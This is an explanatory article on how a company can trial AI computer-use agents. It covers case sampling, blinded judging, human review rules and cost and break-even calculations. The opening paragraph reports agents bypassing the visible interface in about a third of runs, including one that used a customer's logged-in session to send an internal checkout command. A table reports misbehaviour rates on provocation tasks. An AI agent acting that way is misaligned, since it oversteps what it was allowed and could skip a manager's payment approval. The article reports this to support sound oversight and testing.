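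The team also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for risky shortcuts and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 struggled with a moving pop-up, so it read the site's source code, found an internal command for opening the checkout page, and sent it using the customer's logged-in session. The agent reached the right page and received full marks. The category is broad and includes harmless shortcuts like this one, but in a finance system the same behavior could take an agent past the screen where a manager is supposed to approve a payment.

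Newer models appear to be more careful. OpenAI built a set of computer-use tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, and published the rate for each model:

| Model | Misbehaviour rate | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

OpenAI designed this test and sells the model that did best on it. Rates of misbehaviour should be far lower in ordinary work. The last column is the most useful for a company. Automatic review, in which a separate system checks the agent's actions, removed about four fifths of Sol's misbehaviour, so a company that tests an agent without the safeguards it will run with could greatly overestimate how dangerous it is.

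### Choosing the cases

Suppose a finance department wants to test an agent on three workflows, including reconciliation, which means matching a supplier's statement against the company's own records. The figures here are invented:

| Workflow | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours a month | Cases in trial | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoice | 600 | 6 | 60 | 20 | 95% |
| Expense claim | 120 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 70% |
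| Reconciliation | 10 | 180 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

If the department picked 60 of the month's jobs at random, it would probably get one reconciliation or none, although reconciliations take up nearly a quarter of the hours. A better sample would have 20 jobs of each type, going back two months for the reconciliations, with the results then weighted. Within each type, the cases should be consecutive or random ones from the files, with the missing receipts and duplicate suppliers left in, because good examples picked by a manager would make the trial as tidy as a benchmark.

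The department would accept 90% of the agent's work if weighted by number of cases, but 70% if weighted by hours. The second figure is closer to the share of labour the agent could save, but the department should decide on each workflow separately, based on that workflow's results. Here it might hand over invoices, keep testing expense claims and leave reconciliations to people. With only twenty cases, the 70% acceptance rate for expense claims is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

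### Judging the work

The department should write down what it will accept before anyone sees a result. Otherwise people tend to excuse errors in work that looks good. The written standard should list the details that must be exactly right, the faults a colleague could fix in a minute, and the side effects that make the work an automatic failure.

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes an error that is easy to miss. In a vaccine-booking task for a patient named Jeniffer, GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" four times. The booking site accepted the misspelling, and the confirmation page looked fine. A reviewer without a written standard might well have approved the booking too.

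The agent should attempt each case at least three times from the same starting point, so that the department can calculate pass^3 as well as average success. This requires a copy of the accounting system, or at least a way to stop the agent before it submits anything. For every run, someone should record the cost, how long it took, each time a person had to help, and everything the agent changed. Comparing the accounting records before and after a run is an easy way to find changes that nobody asked for.

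Employees should do the same cases as the agent, and the judges should see all the results mixed together without names. Employees make mistakes too, so the agent should be compared with them rather than held to a standard of perfection. If judges accept 92% of the employees' claims, an agent at 90% is doing well. Blinding the judges helps, although the GDPval comparisons showed that it doesn't always work.

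Two judges should assess each result separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Dong and colleagues used a similar process to audit benchmark verdicts, but they couldn't resolve five of 150 runs because the recordings didn't contain enough evidence. Keeping the screenshots prevents some of these unresolved cases.

Judging the results may cost more than running the agent. Three attempts at each of 60 cases make 180 runs, which cost $2,700 at $15 each. The employees' versions add 60 more results, for a total of 240. If two judges each spend ten minutes on every result, judging takes 80 hours and costs $3,200 at $40 an hour.

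A company also has to decide how much checking to keep once the agent is in use. *READY or Not* (2026), from Scale AI, treats this as part of the test. The company sets a reliability target for the agent and its human reviewers together, then looks for the cheapest rule for deciding which cases people review, such as sending them every claim above $500. It then confirms the rule on cases not used to choose it, because a rule tuned to 60 cases will look better on those 60 than on new ones.

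In Scale AI's comparison, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases to reach a 76% target, and 29.6% of another's. For a company, that difference in staff time could easily matter more than a few points on a leaderboard. But 76% would be far too low for payments, and a higher target would presumably require more review.

Such rules depend on reviewers catching the errors, and they may not. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people check AI's work has relied mostly on controlled studies with artificial tasks. A company can test its own reviewers by adding a few results with known mistakes to the work they check.

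The trial's results apply only to the version tested. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues found that a newer model broke an agent that had been working, and kept the old model running alongside the new one. The company should save its test cases and run them again before every upgrade.

### What a finished task costs

The cost per finished task is the cost per attempt divided by the full-completion rate. When OSWorld 2.0 launched, it was about $351 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. Figures from Sai's developer, Simular, put Sai's cost at about $56 in August. In October, Simular reported $14.34 per attempt and 41.7% completion on a newer release, OSWorld 2.1, which works out to about $34 per finished task.

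Much of the cost depends on the harness. *StateAct* (2026) ran the same Opus 4.8 in a harness that uses the programs' internal state before turning to screenshots. The model completed 26.9% of the tasks at about $7.80 per attempt, or $29 per finished task, a twelfth of the launch figure.

These numbers exclude the cost of checking the agent's work. The company doesn't know which attempts succeeded, so somebody has to check them all. MiniMax M3 looked cheap at $52 per finished task because each attempt cost only $2.40. If each check costs $10, the cost per finished task rises to $12.40 divided by the 0.046 success rate, or about $270.

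A fuller calculation compares the agent with an employee, as the GDPval estimate did for time, but in money and with a separate cost for repairs. The average cost of getting one task done with the agent's help is

a + R + (1 − w) × F

where a is the cost of an attempt, R the cost of reviewing it, w the share of results the company accepts, and F the cost of putting right a result it rejects. The agent saves money if the total is below H, the cost of having an employee do the task from the start. If rejected work has to be done again from scratch, F equals H, and the break-even success rate is

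w = (a + R) / H

Take a task of the median length in OSWorld 2.0, 1.6 hours, and an employee who costs the company $40 an hour, including benefits. H is then $64. If a review takes 15 minutes, R is $10. The table assumes that the company would accept exactly the tasks that the benchmark counts as complete:

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Completed | Break-even rate | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
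| Claude Opus 4.8, launch | $72.40 | 20.6% | None | $133 |
| GPT-5.5, launch | $25.50 | 13.0% | 55% | $91 |
| Sai, August | $15.70 | 28.25% | 40% | $72 |
| Opus 4.8 in StateAct | $7.80 | 26.9% | 28% | $65 |
| Sai, October | $14.34 | 41.7% | 38% | $62 |

At launch, Opus 4.8 cost more per attempt than the employee did, so it would not have saved money even if every attempt had succeeded. Only Sai's October result cost less than the employee's $64, by about $2.

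Small changes in the assumptions matter more than the differences between the last few rows. The 15-minute review time may be optimistic. Experts in the GDPval study took about 27% as long to review a task as to do it. Here that would mean a 26-minute review, which would raise Sai's break-even rate from 38% to 49%. If one task in 200 also leads to an undetected mistake that costs $1,000, that adds $5 per task and eliminates the saving.

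If an employee can repair a rejected result in half the time the whole task would take, F falls to $32 and Sai's total to $43. At that price the agent would be worth using even if it never finished a task by itself. A high partial score could then save money, provided the remaining faults are easy to find. But a customer record entered under the wrong name, with invoices and payments already attached to it, might take longer to fix than it would have taken to enter correctly.

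Because review and rework both cost staff time, the calculation also depends on pay. The agent breaks even when an hour of the employee's time costs

a / (w × h − r)

where h is the hours the task takes a person and r the hours a review takes. For Sai in October this is about $34. GPT-5.5's launch result has no break-even wage. With a success rate of 13%, it would save an average of 12.5 minutes per attempt, and checking its work would take 15. A cheaper model wouldn't help with that, since even a free agent would waste the reviewer's time.

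### Zero failures in the trial

Suppose the agent gets all 20 invoices right. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If an agent processes 20 invoices without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about 15%. At 600 invoices a month, that would allow as many as 90 bad ones. The limit falls to about 5% after 60 error-free invoices and 1% after 300.

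The n in the formula should be the number of different cases, so running 20 invoices three times each gives an n of 20, not 60. An agent that can read a supplier's layout once will probably read it every time, so the repeats measure the agent's consistency but provide little evidence of how it would handle other suppliers' invoices.

Few companies will run a trial with 300 cases of every workflow, but they can collect the cases during ordinary work. The agent prepares each invoice, an employee approves it, and the department keeps count. At 600 invoices a month, it would reach 300 cases in two weeks. At ten reconciliations a month, it would need two and a half years, and the model would have changed several times by then. A company is unlikely ever to collect enough cases of a long, infrequent workflow to justify dropping the human check.
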